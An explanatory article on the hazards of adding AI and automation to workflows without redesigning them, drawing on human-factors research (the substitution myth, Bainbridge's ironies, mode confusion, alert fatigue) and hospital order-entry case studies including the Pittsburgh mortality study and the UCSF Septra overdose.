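# Hazards of adding AI to existing workflows without redesigning them

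## What is the difference between adding AI to a workflow and redesigning the workflow?

Most organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) already have workflows that developed around people, and many add the new tool without changing the rest. For example, a hospital adds a computed risk score to its patient records, or an insurer has software draft letters that clerks used to write, while the other steps, staffing and duties stay the same. Often this does no harm, but sometimes people misread what the system is doing, stop responding to its warnings, miss errors in output they have to check, or cannot tell who is responsible for a decision. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have examined such problems since the 1940s, mainly in cockpits, industrial plants and, later, hospitals. Much of the automation they studied followed fixed rules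 and was not AI, so their findings need checking before anyone applies them to AI.

A workflow is the sequence of steps, people, tools and hand-offs that gets a piece of work done. The definition in a handbook for nurses from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (2008) similarly includes people and resources along with tasks. Another US government definition, in the eCQI Resource Center's *Workflow*, covers both mental and physical activities in clinical care. The mental activities are easy to overlook because a new tool can change what people have to think about without changing any visible step.

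A retrofit puts a new tool into an existing workflow and leaves its steps, roles and staffing largely unchanged. A redesign changes the steps, roles, staffing or decision rules to suit what the new tool does well and badly.

*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) gives the example of Ford, which in the early 1980s employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Before paying for a purchase, clerks had to match 14 items of data across the order, the loading dock's receipt and the supplier's invoice, and they spent most of their time on the cases that did not match. Managers first planned to tidy up the process and install new computers, which they expected to cut staff by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, a smaller rival, which did the same job with five people.

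Ford changed the rule instead. It would pay when the goods arrived, and it asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. Buyers now entered each order in a shared database. The clerk at the dock checked deliveries against it and sent back anything without a matching order. A computer compared three items and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, staff numbers fell by 75%. The two percentages deserve some caution because Hammer ran a consultancy and the comparison sets a result against a forecast. Even so, it is clear enough that faster computers would have sped up a comparison that the redesign made mostly unnecessary.

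Retrofit and redesign are the ends of a range, and some changes fall between them. Hammer also suggested asking what would happen if a manager reviewed only purchase requests above $500, which would change only one decision rule. A firm could keep its invoices, let software match them, and retrain a few clerks to handle the exceptions. AI use in most firms is still narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 57% of those firms used it in three functions or fewer. Narrow use means that the tool usually sits among work that runs without it, though it does not prove that a firm has skipped redesign.

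### The substitution myth

Most retrofits rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one step while everything around that step carries on as before. Human-factors researchers call this the substitution myth. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) takes the term from *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) and explains why the assumption is wrong. Automating part of a task also creates new dependencies, because someone has to set the machine up, know what it is doing and pick up the work where it stops. The people with the machine now have a different task that calls for different skills, even though to an onlooker they seem to be doing the old task faster.

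Bradshaw and colleagues argue that, despite the usual promises, handing work to a machine tends to create new mental work, often at the worst moment. Designers expect users to need less knowledge, but users need new knowledge, and they may lack the context for a decision because they took no part in the steps leading up to it. Organisations also use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, which the article calls the law of stretched systems. This is a problem when adding AI to an existing workflow, because managers have often counted on using the time the tool saves to check it.

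For example, barcode scanning in hospitals lets nurses confirm that the right patient gets the right drug without relying on memory. But the code is on the patient's wrist, which can be hard to reach. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality described nurses who scanned copies of the codes from a key ring instead, so the scan no longer confirmed that they had the right patient.

The myth has roots in respected research. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people do better with what machines do better, and designers used such lists to divide up work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected that automation changes the practice itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so dividing work by comparative strength misses the main effect. (The initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Such lists can still help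 with a first guess about which steps a machine might do, but they leave out how the steps will fit together afterwards. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) cites evidence that this way of thinking persists even in organisations at the forefront of automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what the remaining person faces is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room watch over continuous production. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines it more sharply as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

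Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to make a sensible job. They are often the hard parts, and the operator gets little support in doing them.

One of the tasks left to the operator is monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than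 a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and has no good basis for that either.

The operator's other remaining task is to take over when something goes wrong. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to build a current picture of the plant. Yet something unusual is probably happening, so the job needs someone more skilled and less busy than average.

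A retrofit can look safe for years because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills. Their successors will lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

She suggested several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also cited a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check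 the computer as well.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments and experience in industrial plants, with no new data. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Modes, alerts and oversight

Much of the evidence on retrofits comes from two machines. One is the flight management system, the computer that airline pilots program with their route. Before departure they enter the airports, the points to pass on the way, the aircraft's weight and the cruising altitude. The system calculates a path and suitable speeds and shows the route on a map. Once the pilots engage it, it steers the aircraft through the autopilot and can control engine thrust. Pilots can also bypass the route and dial in a heading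 or an altitude.

A mode, such as caps lock on a keyboard, is a system state that determines what an input does or what a display means. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode the system is in or what it will do next. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) points out that this kind of error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently from one mode to another. Some cockpit systems change mode without a direct instruction from the pilot.

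An electronic health record is the software hospital staff use to keep patient records and to order and document care. A doctor reads test results and earlier notes in it, then writes new notes. Prescriptions go in through computerised order entry, which replaces paper forms for drugs and tests. Nurses see the order and record that they have given the drug. Clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient, often runs inside the same software. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality observed that the sequence of screens reflects the developer's idea of how the work is done. A hospital that buys the software therefore also gets a workflow, which may not fit the way its staff work.

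An alert is a message or sound that draws a person's attention to something that may need action. Its positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. If a system warns of an infection 100 times and 10 of those warnings are correct, the value is 10%. The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without following them. A high rate can mean that users are careless or that the alerts aren't useful, since a dismissal may be correct. Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in how often people respond appropriately to alerts, linked to the alerts being numerous, irrelevant or repetitive.

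Human oversight is a person's duty and practical ability to check, correct or stop an automated system. A line in a procedure is enough to assign the duty, but not to provide the ability. Christoffersen and Woods held that users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Without that, automation bias becomes more likely, meaning that people follow a system's output, or fail to act because it gives no alert, when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Workplace rules can also encourage people to follow the system. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, a perspective article on hospitals, Modi (2026) noted that if clinicians must justify in writing any departure from the AI's advice, agreeing may feel safer than using their own judgement.

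### Why organisations choose retrofits

Companies often have good reasons to choose a retrofit, even if it may look careless. It costs less at the start, it is quicker, and managers can withdraw it if it disappoints. Redesign is riskier. Even Hammer, who urged companies to do it, called it "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result".

Familiar designs have a further advantage where regulators certify equipment. Cockpit designers told Woods and Sarter that they had wanted to go further, but that cost, deadlines, regulations and compatibility with the previous design held them back. Airlines also wanted to keep pilot training short. Under these pressures, any change exposes a company to financial and competitive risk, while "you approved this before" is a strong argument. Woods and Sarter thought this slowed progress, but the caution is partly reasonable because the existing arrangement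 in aviation has a very good safety record and a new one would not yet have a record.

The old steps are also a fallback. Staff who still know how to do the job without the tool can carry on when it breaks down, at least until their skill fades in the way Bainbridge described. Old steps may also serve purposes that nobody has written down. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality gives the example of a nurse who, on the way off shift, reminds housekeeping that a room needs cleaning. Few process charts would include that reminder, and a redesign could easily remove it. Hammer described a habit that had outlived its purpose, in which a company sends foreign accounts to the corner desk because Mary, who spoke French, sat there twenty years ago. The two habits can look alike to an outsider, so it is reasonable to keep both until someone has found out which is still useful.

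Other motives for adding AI without redesign are weaker. According to Modi, competition, policy expectations and the wish to appear innovative push hospitals to install AI before they have reworked anything. Clinicians then have to verify risk scores, acknowledge obvious alerts and explain their disagreements with the AI, on top of all their earlier duties. The hospital still saves up front, but some of that saving comes from shifting work to staff, which the project budget does not show.

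### A framework that starts from the workflow

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, mainly proposes studying the whole workflow, whereas most studies look at a single task. Suppose an AI tool saves 20 minutes on each draft, but checking takes 15 minutes and one draft in ten needs an hour of repair. Measuring only the drafting step would show a 20-minute saving, even though the whole workflow takes an average of one minute longer per draft.

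To see such effects, an organisation would record what the AI may generate, recommend, decide or carry out. It would also record where people review or override the AI, and how the workflow handles unfamiliar cases and failures. The white paper sets six conditions a workflow must meet before AI counts as augmenting the work.

| Condition | What it requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
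| Durable net value | The gain survives a full count of review, rework, recovery and mental strain | The saved work turns up elsewhere |
| Meaningful human control | People have the competence, time, information and authority to override, and can work through an outage | Approval becomes a ceremony |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Named people hold decisions, escalation and fallback | Errors have no owner |
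| Deepening learning | Workers go on building expertise and judgement | Workers depend on the AI's output |
| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and routes upward survive | Junior roles disappear |
| Job purpose | The job keeps its motivation and agency | AI gets the desirable tasks |

An organisation can assess the first three at launch and at regular reviews. The last three, which affect the others, need years of observation. The tasks easiest to give to AI are frequent, well defined and simple to check, and junior staff learn judgement from those same tasks. Bainbridge's problem of borrowed skill can therefore occur in an office too. A workflow can pass every test at launch and later lose its human control without any change in procedure, because the next generation of reviewers never learned the work.

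Wu and colleagues decide how much to delegate by considering whether a qualified person can spot a failure in the output, whether anyone can undo an error before it causes serious harm, and what follows if the decision is wrong. In their example of a social survey, an AI interviewer may reword questions and ask follow-ups within limits that researchers have approved, and may make a first pass at sorting the answers. The researchers set the purpose, write the core questions, interpret the findings and draft the initial sorting scheme themselves, partly so that the AI's version does not anchor them and partly so that junior colleagues learn. They also keep a record of what the AI asked each person. Adding the AI interviewer to the old survey without redesigning it, and having a researcher sign off the results, would give little assurance if that researcher could not see how the questions had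 changed.

The framework is a synthesis of workshop discussions, and nobody has yet shown that workflows meeting its conditions do better. The survey pilot is still a proposal. The conditions have no thresholds, and many workplaces without any AI would fail the last three. For now, the framework is useful for showing what ordinary statistics omit. In Singapore, 28.5% of firms reported adopting AI, and 70.7% of the adopters reported higher productivity, but Wu and colleagues note that these figures do not fully account for verification, rework and recovery. Firms reported redesigning roles (18.9%) more often than cutting staff (6.2%).

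### Which lessons carry over to AI

A finding about older automation is more likely to hold for AI if it depends on people rather than the machine. People still lose attention when little happens, lose skills without practice, and need time to check work. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what might apply to office processes. They expected gaps in understanding and misplaced trust to matter just as much there, and thought the division of labour would make these problems worse, since an office worker who handles one step may never see the whole process. They also warned that the original studies mostly concerned physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and ended with 15 research questions. There are good reasons to expect the findings to hold in offices, but this still needs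 testing.

Pilots cannot stop the aircraft to think, but this time pressure may not apply to work such as contract review, which can usually wait until tomorrow. In such work, having to take over suddenly from the AI should be less of a problem, and the volume of material to review should be a bigger one.

Making an AI tool more reliable may make its remaining errors harder to catch. When a tool errs every few minutes, its reviewer has to do a lot of checking but stays alert and in practice. As the tool improves, the reviewer becomes more like the operator Bainbridge describes, who is bored because the machine seldom fails. A better model therefore does not by itself remove the hazard.

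The largest difference is that a manual can list an autopilot's modes and a trainer can teach them, but an AI system that has learned from data has no comparable list. Its wrong answers may also read as smoothly as its right ones, which makes it hard to follow Bainbridge's advice that systems should fail obviously. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, adds that AI which adapts itself limits what managers can regulate from above. He sees two ways to respond: use only systems of proven reliability, or accept less reliable ones under strict human oversight. An organisation that chooses the second has to pay for the oversight, but adding AI without redesigning the workflow leaves staffing unchanged.

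Existing safeguards may not transfer either. In MIT CSAIL's *Why You Can't Just Swap Humans for AI*, the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama warned that replacing people one for one wastes what AI does better and introduces failures that people did not have. Peer review, management hierarchies and compliance checks developed around predictable human failings, such as fatigue and inconsistency. A reviewer who knows what a tired colleague's mistakes look like may have no reason to suspect a tidy, confidently worded paragraph that cites a nonexistent document.

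## What happened when hospitals moved prescribing onto computers?

Computerised order entry has prevented many prescribing errors but also introduced new ones. Prescriptions reach the pharmacy quickly and in legible type, and the software can warn about allergies and harmful drug interactions. The systems described here followed fixed rules and were not AI.

The early results were good. Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, found that order entry more than halved the rate of serious medication errors that nobody caught in time. Most of the fall was in near misses, meaning errors that could have injured a patient but did not. These fell by 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98 per 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). Preventable injuries from drugs fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference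 that could easily be due to chance.

Bates's group later followed three medical units through three increasingly sophisticated versions of a system. Medication errors other than missed doses fell by 81%, from 142 per 1,000 patient-days before the system to 26.6 with the final version. But dose errors with potassium chloride, which is dangerous in excess, rose from 77 in the first period after installation to 101 in the second. The hospital then revised the screens for ordering it, and the last period had no such errors. The 81% therefore includes the effect of years of repairs, so a hospital that installs a system and leaves it alone should expect a smaller drop.

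Other studies also found fewer errors, though less consistently. Medical Economics' *New study* summarises a review of 12 studies in which order entry reduced medication errors in adults by 66% compared with handwriting. The results varied widely, only one of the 12 studies was a randomised trial, and the review found no substantial improvement in patient safety. Results in intensive care were more mixed. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2022) describes an earlier review of five studies, three of which found fewer errors and two of which found more. The increases were probably due to preset options on the ordering screens, which staff sometimes ignored or bypassed.

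### Errors that the software made easier

The best-known study of the new errors, *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005), began as research on stress and other causes of prescribing mistakes among junior doctors at a 750-bed teaching hospital. The ordering system came up in the interviews as a possible cause, so the researchers added questions about it. They held 32 interviews and five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and watched pharmacists review orders. They also surveyed 261 junior doctors, nearly nine in ten of those who regularly ordered drugs on the system.

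Researchers identified 22 situations in which the software made a prescribing error more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered across screens or across computer systems that did not share it. The other twelve arose because the software's rules did not match how staff organised their work.

Doctors used the ordering screen to look up doses of unfamiliar drugs, but the amounts it showed were the sizes the pharmacy bought and stored. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg and the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered that. In the survey, 73% said they had used the display in the past three months to find a low dose for a drug they seldom prescribed. The stock sizes were correct, but nothing on the screen indicated that they weren't recommended doses.

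Some patients went without antibiotics because the hospital still relied on a paper reminder after it moved prescribing onto computers. Doctors needed a specialist's approval to prescribe many antibiotics, and the approval generally lasted three days. On the second day, staff put a sticker on the patient's paper chart to remind doctors to renew it. Doctors now ordered drugs mainly from the electronic chart, so they missed the sticker, and the ordering system had no reminder. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen a patient go without an antibiotic because renewal was unintentionally delayed. Some gaps continued indefinitely because nobody could tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

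A patient whose dose was changed could also receive both the old dose and the new one, because doctors had to enter the new order and cancel the old one separately. If a doctor forgot to cancel the old order, the patient might get a drug every six hours and also every eight. The mistake was hard to notice because a doctor might need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. About half of the doctors (51%) said they had cancelled a drug several hours late because they had not seen the full list.

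To record doses, nurses had to stop giving drugs, find a terminal, log on and enter the time of each dose separately. They reported recording up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift. Doctors who knew this went looking for nurses to ask when a patient had actually received a drug, which interrupted both of them. Allergy warnings appeared only after a doctor had placed the order. Doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacist, so part of that duty moved to another profession without anyone deciding that it should.

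Koppel and colleagues measured how often doctors encountered risky situations, but did not count injuries. They also did not compare the computer system with paper prescribing, where many of the same errors occurred. The hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. Across the eight risks with detailed figures, the share of doctors who had observed each risk ranged from 51% to 92%. The abstract gives the share as three quarters for each risk, which is closer to an average.

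The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which had funded the study, thought the problems would pass. Its director, Carolyn Clancy, said in a press release that the findings were typical of products early in their implementation (AHRQ, 2005). This explanation fits poorly, because the hospital had used the system since 1997, five years before the research began. Clancy also cautioned that one hospital and one product may not represent the industry. That is fair, though the product had at one time held as much as 60% of the market, and some of the errors have also occurred elsewhere. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 reported errors, lists misrouted orders, wrong doses and duplicate orders among the most frequent.

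Koppel and colleagues considered many of the problems easy to correct, and most of their advice was about how work was organised. They wanted hospitals to look hard for problems, because staff who are good at working around a fault also hide it from managers. They also rejected the substitution myth, writing that "substitution of technology for people is a misunderstanding of both".

### Three children's hospitals

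Researchers at three American children's hospitals examined whether order entry changed the number of deaths, and they got three different answers.

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether computerised order entry would reduce deaths at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced the system, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other factors linked to death, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) were 3.28 times as high under the new system.

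Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, gave a practical explanation in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Writing an order by hand took seconds, while ordering for a child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. If the first drug made the child worse, the doctor could not immediately order another, because the record was locked while a pharmacist was using it. Before the change, a nurse at the bedside could get urgent drugs straight from a dispensing machine, but afterwards staff had to put the order through the computer first. Carcillo thought the designers had an ordinary ward in mind, where a few minutes' delay seldom matters.

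The Pittsburgh hospital changed much more than its software, though the case is often cited as a warning about software. It moved drugs from the bedside to the hospital pharmacy, according to Carr and First's *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (2014). It made the switch in six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), and Han's team acknowledged that this speed may have contributed to the deaths. Rosenbloom, Harrell and colleagues (2006) titled their objection *Perceived increase in mortality after process and policy changes*, calling the increase "perceived" and tying it to the new processes and policies.

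The hospital did redesign its workflow, but it changed emergency care to suit the software when it needed to do the reverse. A bad redesign can be as dangerous as adding a tool to an unchanged workflow. This one was perhaps more dangerous, because it removed the quick route to drugs that staff would otherwise have fallen back on.

The study also has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. Five months don't cover every season, so the two periods may have differed in seasonal illness. They also involved different children, and statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. It would be rash to attribute all of the extra deaths to order entry. Still, the increase was large, and the delays Carcillo described could plausibly kill a child who needs drugs immediately.

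*Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in a Seattle children's intensive care unit during the 13 months after installation. Staff there had prepared standard order sets, which reduced time at the keyboard by letting a doctor order a group of commonly needed treatments together. They kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in an emergency, which Carcillo had doubted a hospital would permit, since managers would ask why they had bought the system at all. They also stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face.

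These precautions directly address the Pittsburgh delays, and Del Beccaro and colleagues considered the lessons of early implementation problems essential to their success. But the study had no comparison group that installed the system without the precautions, so it can't show which of them helped, or whether deaths would have risen without them.

The third hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, reported an improvement. Its *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) announced that deaths across the hospital had fallen by 20% over 18 months following a 2007 launch. The researchers noted that other efforts to improve care may have contributed. Other things also changed in Pittsburgh when deaths rose there, so anyone who discounts that result for this reason should also discount Stanford's.

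| Hospital | Patients studied | Period after installation | Change in deaths | Other possible influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 5 months | Rose from 2.8% to 6.6% | Six-day switch, new rules for obtaining drugs, season |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 13 months | No change | Order sets, emergency route to drugs, lessons from earlier problems |
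| Stanford | Patients across the hospital | 18 months | Fell by 20% | Other programmes to improve care |

The three hospitals studied different groups of patients over different periods and prepared their staff differently, so their results do not amount to a trial of one product at three sites. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) collected comments on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies from seven specialists in order entry. They concluded that the two studies do not contradict each other and are "almost non-comparable", because both the research designs and the installations differed. They argued that the outcome often depends more on the organisation than on the particular technology, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one failure or a few successes.

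That verdict is expert opinion, and people who work on such systems may prefer to blame the installation. But the verdict matches the details. The delays Carcillo described came from slow screens combined with hospital rules, and a hospital can change its rules without waiting for a new version of the software.

### The overdose at UCSF

When Koppel and colleagues published their study, only 5% to 9% of American hospitals had order entry. The federal government then offered about $30 billion in incentives for electronic health records. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), estimated in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the share of hospitals and doctors' offices working digitally rose from 10% in 2008 to more than 70%. Hospitals had much less time to go digital than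 most industries. Wachter pointed out in a talk covered by The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) that most industries take 10 or 20 years, which leaves time to find problems and deal with them.

UCSF had a system that Wachter regarded as arguably the best on the market, with alerts, a dispensing robot and barcodes. In 2013 staff at its children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times the correct dose of a common antibiotic. Wachter attended the hospital's inquiry, later interviewed the staff involved, and wrote a book tracing the error from start to finish.

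The boy had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a colonoscopy. He took about a dozen drugs, including the antibiotic Septra, which he took at home as one pill twice a day. Septra contains two drugs, and doctors measure its dose by one of them, trimethoprim. Each pill contained 160 mg of trimethoprim.

Doctors often prescribe for children by weight. They enter a dose in milligrams per kilogram, and the software multiplies it by the weight in the record. It then rounds the result to an amount that a nurse can measure or break off a tablet, as AHRQ's *Weighty Mistake* explains. The UCSF system also accepted a total dose in milligrams. The unit setting was therefore a mode, like caps lock, and a doctor could type the same number and get a very different prescription depending on the unit on the screen.

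The mistake happened while two people were correcting an order. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, describes how a pharmacist told the doctor that she needed to change her original entry so that the dose would be 160 mg. The software kept the unit from the previous entry, which was milligrams per kilogram. The doctor typed 160, meaning the total dose. For a boy weighing about 38.6 kg, the calculation then runs as follows:

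- 160 mg per kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg
- 6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per pill = 38.6 pills

That is 38.5 pills to the nearest half, though many accounts round it up to 39. The mistaken rate and the strength of the pill were both 160, so the order came to one pill per kilogram of the boy's weight. 160 was also the number everybody expected to see. According to Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, the staff saw that the numbers were right and missed the wrong unit.

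The hospital's current guide for children, UCSF's *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, gives a usual dose of 5 mg per kg and a maximum of 160 mg for mild to moderate infections. For severe infections, the maximum by mouth or feeding tube is 320 mg. The boy's order was 32 times the usual dose per kg and about 19 times the 320 mg maximum. Software that refused doses above the maximum would have stopped the order, but the UCSF system issued warnings that staff could dismiss.

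Both the doctor and the pharmacist received an alert, and both dismissed it. Wachter described the pharmacist as sharing a space the size of a camper van with three colleagues while alerts came up on every other drug. So many alerts were trivial that staff had stopped paying attention to them. Seegert adds that the software could not distinguish a serious error from a slight inaccuracy, so a warning about an enormous overdose did not stand out.

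The order then went to the $7 million robot, which packed the pills. In earlier years a pharmacy technician would have poured them from a jar, and Wachter thought the technician would probably have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. This is a reasonable guess. Nobody had listed noticing absurd quantities among a technician's duties, so a plan to automate the counting could easily leave it out.

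The last person who could have stopped the error was a young nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, and she thought the dose was strange. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Wachter's account adds that she did not want to look foolish and did not feel entitled to hold things up. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she believed her barcode scanner would show for certain whether the dose was right.

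The nurse scanned the first pill, and the system showed that she needed 38 more. The scanner checks whether the nurse is giving what the doctor ordered and the pharmacist approved, not whether the order makes sense. The nurses described earlier bypassed this check by scanning copies of barcodes kept on a key ring, but this nurse used the scanner as the hospital intended, and it made her more confident in a wrong dose.

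The boy swallowed all the pills. Hours later he felt numb and confused, and then he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. The hospital fired no one and changed the software and its own procedures.

### Checks that relied on each other

Wachter counted five or six chances to catch the error after the doctor entered it. He explained the outcome with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident occurs when the holes line up. At UCSF, the safeguards failed together partly because people at each stage relied on the earlier stages. The Swiss cheese model is useful, but it can make this failure look like bad luck.

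Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one wrong dose in ten. If they judge independently, one wrong dose in a thousand gets past all three. If the pharmacist and the nurse accept whatever the doctor has entered, one in ten gets through. Real hospitals fall somewhere in between. The nurse had doubts, but the earlier approvals and the scanner both gave her reason to set them aside, and both depended on the same mistaken entry.

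A paper order, Wachter noted, would have given the drug's name, the number of pills and how often to take them. Everyone who handled it would have seen a number of pills, which is easy to compare with experience. The electronic order began as a dose per kilogram, which the software converted into pills. UCSF had kept the same sequence of approvals by doctor, pharmacist and nurse, but the software changed what each of them had to check. A doctor now had to watch a unit setting, and a pharmacist had to pick out one important warning among many trivial ones.

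No part of this system predicted anything or made a judgement. The software multiplied correctly and the robot counted correctly. A more capable tool might well have flagged a dose of 38.5 pills, which would have helped. But if an AI system had drawn on the same mistaken order and confidently recommended the dose, the nurse would have had one more reason to carry on. An added check is most useful when it uses different information, such as the dose the boy took at home.

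One case cannot show how often such errors happen, and counts of them are also unreliable. In an interview with AHRQ, Wachter mentioned a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology, a figure he thought was probably too low. If a doctor ignores an important alert after 57 others that day, whoever files the report may blame the doctor and not mention the software. Still, he had no doubt that hospitals are safer with computers than without them. Studies of prescribing errors mostly support him, though the evidence is clearer for errors than for injuries.

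### Changing the work after the installation

Wachter thought hospitals had misjudged what kind of change they were making. In The Hospitalist's *Bob Wachter's New Book Examines Healthcare in Digital Age* (2015), he distinguished technical change, in which people follow a set of new rules and things work out, from adaptive change, which needs close involvement from the people who do the work. Hospitals had treated computers as technical change. He contrasted this with Boeing, where, he told UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), pilots spend thousands of hours testing a new cockpit while engineers sit behind them and watch. (Boeing's later record complicates the comparison.)

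Some of what hospitals lost had never been anyone's formal task. Doctors used to go to the radiology department to look at X-rays, and they discussed their patients with the radiologists there. Once the images appeared on every computer, doctors stopped going, and the conversations ended without anyone having decided to end them. Wachter wanted hospitals to work out what had been useful in the old routine and find a new way to do it, rather than bring the routine back unchanged.

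Computers also made it easy to give doctors more work. Paper limited how much an insurer or a hospital's quality department could ask a doctor to write down. With a computer, each could add a checkbox. Each request may have been reasonable, but nobody was responsible for the total, and Wachter described the result as about a thousand cases of "one more thing". He told GBH that many doctors now did the same day's work as before, then two to four hours of digital work at home.

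He expected the largest gains to come from rethinking the work once people understood what the technology did well and badly. He told AHRQ that other industries had seen little benefit when they first introduced computers, and that the gains came 5, 10 or 15 years later, mainly because people had reorganised the work. His view rests on interviews and one hospital's experience, and it does not cover how to protect patients in the meantime. He said he would not go to a hospital without electronic records and barcodes, but he thought patients might be wise to avoid one that had just installed a new system.

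## Why do operators lose track of what the automation is doing?

Operators lose track of automation most easily when one control has several meanings, the system changes mode without an instruction, the display makes the change hard to notice, and the operator only partly understands how the system works. The dose field at UCSF was a control with several meanings, because the same number could produce two very different prescriptions. Most of the evidence on mode confusion comes from aviation, where researchers have tested pilots in simulators and investigators have recordings from the last minutes of flights. This cockpit automation followed fixed rules and was not AI.

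Even simple devices can cause mode confusion. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that works both a television and a video recorder. Someone watching a film presses "mute" when the phone rings, and nothing happens because the remote is still set to the recorder. The remote has no display, so the user has to remember which device they last selected.

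Degani once set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator when the traffic sped up. This overrode the cruise control without switching it off. He drove at about 60 for some ten miles, took his foot off the pedal at his exit and expected to coast. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over again and drove it into a junction, which was luckily empty.

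The car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, and the switches looked the same whether it was engaged or just turned on. Andre and Degani mapped each state of the system and showed that even a driver who understood it perfectly could not tell from the controls whether the car would coast or speed up. The driver would have to remember pressing a button ten miles earlier. More training would not have solved this, but a dashboard light might have helped.

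### Mode changes that nobody asked for

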